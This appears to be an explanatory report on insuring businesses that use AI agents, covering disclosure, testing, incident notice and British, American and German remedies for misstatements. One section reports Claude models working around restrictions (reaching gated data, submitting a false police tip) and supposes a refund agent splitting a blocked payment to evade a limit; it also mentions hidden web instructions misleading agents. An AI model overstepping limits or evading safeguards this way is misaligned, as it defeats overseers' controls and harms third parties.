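The last trigger lets the retailer report the effect of an update instead of the update itself. At the agent's usual error rate of 0.04%, a test of 2,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of finding four or more serious errors. If the update raised that rate tenfold, the chance would be about 96%. Each test would cost $2,000 at the marking cost assumed earlier.

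The same test would miss a fivefold increase about 43% of the time. Lowering the trigger to two errors would catch 91% of fivefold increases, but it would also produce a false alarm after almost one in five harmless updates. The insurer can tolerate false alarms if its only response is to ask for a larger test. It should not be able to raise the premium based on two errors alone.

The policy also has to set out what happens after a deployer gives notice of a change. A retailer that expects its insurer to cancel immediately has a reason not to report one. The insurer could instead promise to keep the existing cover in place for 30 days while the two sides agree a price, excluding any new powers of the AI system that the insurer has not accepted.

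If the retailer forgets to give notice, the penalty should be in proportion to the change. English insurers traditionally controlled risk with warranties, and breaching one had much harsher consequences than an increase of risk does in civil-law countries such as Germany (Jing, 2014). Under the Insurance Act, a breach now normally suspends cover until the customer puts it right, rather than ending it permanently. Even a suspension is severe if the retailer's only failure was a late email about the number of conversations. The policy could instead reduce later claims by the share of the premium that the retailer should have paid but didn't.

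### Repeated tests and automatic data

The insurer can use audits as well as notices. Trout and colleagues propose a full audit every year, with tests in between, perhaps quarterly. The audit would have two rounds, with time between them for the customer to fix what the auditors found. A customer that made the fixes would keep its terms, while one that did not might pay more or be unable to renew.

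They also want model developers and cloud companies to supply data automatically, much as some commercial vehicles report how they are driven. The data could include which model version an agent uses, whether anyone has turned off the developer's content filter, how often the agent moves money, and whether it stops for human approval when it should. The data could also reveal a gradual change of use, such as a customer service agent that starts giving financial advice. The retailer might never report such a change, because nobody decided to make it.

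Data from Developer B would not show whether a refund was correct, because the developer cannot see the retailer's payment records. The retailer could send its own hourly totals of refunds and refusals, without customers' names or messages. An insurer that collects this data has to read it, because otherwise it may struggle to complain at renewal that the retailer failed to mention something in the data.

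Automatic data is most useful for adjusting the premium. Weil points to American workers' compensation insurance, which employers buy based on their estimated payroll and settle at the end of the year based on the actual figure. The retailer could similarly pay for two million conversations in advance and owe 10% more if the agent handled 2.2 million. This would correct an honest forecasting error without a dispute over disclosure.

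### When an insurer should hear about an incident

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes several kinds of unintended action by its model Claude, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most were examples of what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

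On 18 July, a Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That interval doesn't show how quickly Anthropic acted once it had found the tip.

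After events like these, Anthropic's liability insurer would want to know whether a website's owner might claim against the company. The owner's insurer would want to know whether the model had reached confidential data. It would have to learn this from its customer, because Anthropic left the organisations' names out of the report, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

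Other businesses that use the same model have no incident to report, but the behaviour may still matter to their insurers because it might affect ordinary work. If the refund agent ran on a model with this tendency and the payment system blocked a $900 refund, the agent might pay $450 twice. The retailer should test for that. If the agent does split payments, the retailer should tell its insurer that the $500 limit does not work as described, even if no one has lost money.

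Most liability policies for professional mistakes and cyberattacks cover claims that arrive during the policy year. They usually also let the policyholder report circumstances that may lead to a claim, so that the current policy covers the claim even if it arrives later. This gives the retailer its own reason to report early. But a notice that "the agent may have made errors" is probably too vague to help. The retailer should identify the fault, the dates and the customers who might be affected.

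Speed matters most while the agent is still causing harm. Trout and colleagues want insurers to have technicians ready to isolate a faulty agent or return it to a safe state, which the lawyers and publicists who handle data breaches can't do. They also warn that evidence can disappear. If hidden instructions on an outside web page misled an agent, the page's owner may have changed it by the time an investigator looks.

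The retailer could agree to report any fault that is still causing losses within 24 hours, and any threatened lawsuit within a week. Near misses need a less demanding rule. The payment system blocked 310 refunds last year, and reporting each one separately would waste time. A monthly count would be enough, with an immediate report only if luck prevented a serious loss. For example, the agent might approve thousands of double refunds overnight that the retailer avoids paying only because its bank's system is down.

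Weil wants courts to award punitive damages for near misses, so that developers pay for the catastrophes they almost caused. This would encourage developers to take more care, but would also make admitting a near miss more costly. An insurer will learn more about the retailer's much smaller near misses if it promises not to raise the premium mid-year because of a report.

A vendor will often discover a fault before the deployer does, so the deployer's deadline for telling its insurer should run from when the deployer finds out. If the fault is in the underlying model, the model's developer is better placed to report it. If 180 of an insurer's 300 customers use that model, one notice from the developer would be faster and clearer than 180 separate notices from customers.

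### What the insurer can do about a wrong disclosure

All of this helps only if the original disclosure was accurate. Suppose the retailer's finance director wrote that staff approve every refund above $200, forgetting that nobody approves the ones the agent pays by email. The insurer charged $100,000 for the policy. It discovers the mistake a few months later, when customers whom the agent wrongly denied refunds bring claims that would cost the insurer $800,000.

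In the UK, the remedy for a mistake that affected the insurer's decision depends on how the mistake happened. Schedule 1 to the Insurance Act, *Insurers' remedies for qualifying breaches*, sets out the remedies. The table applies them to the $800,000 claim, with illustrative figures.

| What the insurer can prove | What it may do | What it pays |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer knew it was breaching its duty, or did not care | Avoid the policy and keep the premium | Nothing |
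| The mistake was honest or careless, but the insurer would have refused any policy | Avoid the policy and return the $100,000 premium | Nothing on the claim |
| It would have made the retailer bear the first $200,000 of a claim | Apply that term from the start | $600,000 |
| It would have charged $160,000 | Reduce the claim in proportion | $500,000 |
| It would have done both | Apply the term, then reduce the rest | $375,000 |

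To calculate the proportionate payment, the insurer divides the premium it charged by the premium it would have charged. Here that is $100,000 ÷ $160,000, or 62.5%, so the insurer pays $500,000 of the $800,000 claim. The retailer, which saved $60,000 in premium, must cover the remaining $300,000.

The reduction applies to what the insurer would otherwise owe, after any limit in the policy. If the claims came to $1.2 million and the policy's limit was $1 million, the insurer would pay $625,000. The mistake doesn't need to have caused the loss. The insurer can reduce the payment even though the customers' claims concern refusals, which have nothing to do with who approves large refunds by email.

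The law firm Clyde & Co (2015) contrasts this with the rule in some other countries, where the customer owes only the missing premium. The Law Commissions rejected that approach because they wanted the customer to have something to lose. Otherwise the retailer could understate its risk every year and pay the extra $60,000 only if it made a claim and the insurer noticed.

The retailer paid five-eighths of the correct premium and gets five-eighths of the cover, so proportionate payment is less of a punishment than it looks. The harm is that the retailer thought it was fully insured, so it didn't put money aside for the rest, as it would have if it had deliberately bought less cover.

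The calculation depends on a premium that the insurer never quoted. Clyde & Co explains that the test is what this particular insurer would have done, not what a reasonable insurer would have done. If the insurer could prove it would have charged $200,000 instead of $160,000, it would pay $400,000. Kennedys' *Proportionate reduction remedies in EL/PL claims* gives previous claims as a common example of what businesses overlook. An insurer can often show how its prices respond to past claims, but AI underwriters may have no settled way to price staff approvals. The retailer should therefore ask to see the insurer's pricing records from before the loss.

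A mistake in a mid-policy change has narrower effects. Suppose the retailer asks in June to give its agent a higher payment limit, carelessly misstates a safeguard, and agrees to a new total premium of $120,000 when the insurer would have charged $150,000. The insurer can then pay only 80% of claims from later events, but must still pay claims from earlier events in full. If the retailer lied, the insurer can treat the whole policy as having ended in June. Retailers may be more willing to report changes if they know that a mistake in the report won't affect earlier claims.

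### How American rescission differs

The same honest mistake could cost the retailer far more in the United States, where an insurer that rescinds a policy normally returns the premium and pays no claims. In New York, for example, an insurer that proved it would have charged $160,000 could probably return the $100,000 premium and pay nothing, while a British insurer would pay $500,000.

This all-or-nothing remedy gives businesses a strong reason to check their answers, but it also makes a minor mistake very valuable to an insurer facing a large claim. The threat of it alone can persuade a customer to give up, as may have happened in *Travelers v International Control Services*.

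According to CMS, an insurer in Germany that would have accepted the risk on different terms generally cannot avoid the policy unless the misstatement was deliberate. It can instead ask to change the terms retrospectively, and if that raises the premium by more than 10%, the customer may cancel. Under these rules, the retailer would probably owe another $60,000 and keep its cover for the claim.

### Who loses when the insurer does not pay

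If a large retailer loses its cover, it may still pay its customers, because it owes them the money anyway. Its shareholders bear the loss. If the agent's mistake cost only the retailer money, as with the double refunds, there are no outside victims.

A small shop with the same $800,000 of claims would probably go bankrupt. Suppose it has $100,000 and no other creditors. If the insurer made a proportionate payment of $500,000, the shop's customers would recover $600,000, or 75% of what it owes them. If the insurer instead rescinded the policy and returned the $100,000 premium, they would recover only $200,000, or 25%, and lose the rest because of a form they never saw.

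Britain lets the victims of an insolvent business claim directly from its liability insurer. *Principles of Insurance Law* (Baskind, 2019) describes how an older version of this law transferred the policyholder's rights to the injured person. But victims get no better rights than the policyholder had, so if the insurer could have avoided the policy or reduced its payment to the business, it can normally do the same when the victims claim.

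### How motor insurance protects victims

Drivers must insure against injuring other people, and the law limits when an insurer can refuse to pay because of the driver's mistakes. Under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, once an injured person wins a court judgment against an insured driver, the insurer generally has to pay the compulsory part of the cover, even if it could have avoided the policy. Since 2019, insurers have been unable to defeat the claim by getting a court to declare the policy void after the accident. The insurer can usually recover from the driver whatever it would not have owed under the policy.

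The Act also stops insurers from relying on certain restrictions against victims, such as those on the driver's age or the car's condition. If the driver has no insurance, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which motor insurers fund, compensates the victim.

Britain has already extended this approach to one kind of AI. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim without waiting for the companies to resolve disputes about the software. The insurer can then recover the money from a policyholder who failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. It can also claim against whoever was responsible for the accident, such as the manufacturer.

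### Whether AI victims should get the same protection

If the law applied the motor rule to the small shop, the insurer would pay the customers $800,000 and try to recover $300,000 from the shop, but it would get little because the shop is bankrupt. Expecting such losses, insurers would have more reason to check an applicant's safeguards before selling the policy rather than after a claim. They would also raise everyone's premiums to pay for the mistakes they failed to catch.

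Motor insurers can't easily lose careful drivers over this extra cost, because every driver has to buy cover. A business that uses a refund agent could go without insurance, leaving its customers worse off than before. The motor rule therefore works best alongside compulsory insurance, up to a fixed amount. It is easier to justify for physical injuries, such as burns from a recalled heater that an agent told a customer was safe, than for disputes over $50 refunds. For smaller financial losses, a rule that made insurers pay victims when the business had made an honest mistake in its disclosure, but not when it had lied, might add less to the premium.

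Fines would punish false disclosures without removing the cover that pays victims, and a regulator could impose one before any loss occurred. But they would have to be large. If a retailer saves $60,000 by lying and has a 10% chance of getting caught, the fine must be at least $600,000 to remove the expected gain. The regulator would also need a way to find the lies, since insurers mostly discover them when they investigate claims. And if the company is already bankrupt, a fine may take money that would otherwise go to its victims. Fines make more sense for large companies that lie deliberately than for a shop that misunderstood its vendor.

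Honest mistakes should be treated differently, and a business can arrange this in its contract. Airmic, a British association for corporate risk and insurance managers, drafted a sample clause under which the customer pays the missing premium instead of taking a reduced claim payment. The retailer would then owe $60,000 and receive the full $800,000. This suits AI insurance because many of the retailer's answers come from a vendor or developer, and the retailer can't check them all.

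The drawback, as the Law Commissions identified, is that a retailer that will owe at most the missing premium has little reason to search carefully. The insurer could offer the clause only to businesses that record whom they asked and what they were told. It could also reward early corrections. The Insurance Act lets a business withdraw or correct a statement before the contract begins, but not afterwards. A policy could extend that right, so that a retailer that finds its mistake in May and reports it within 30 days pays the extra premium and keeps full cover. If it waits until a customer claims, the usual reduction would apply. The clause should not protect a finance director who copies Vendor A's assurance that the agent never pays twice while knowing that the software team has recorded 85 cases in which it did.
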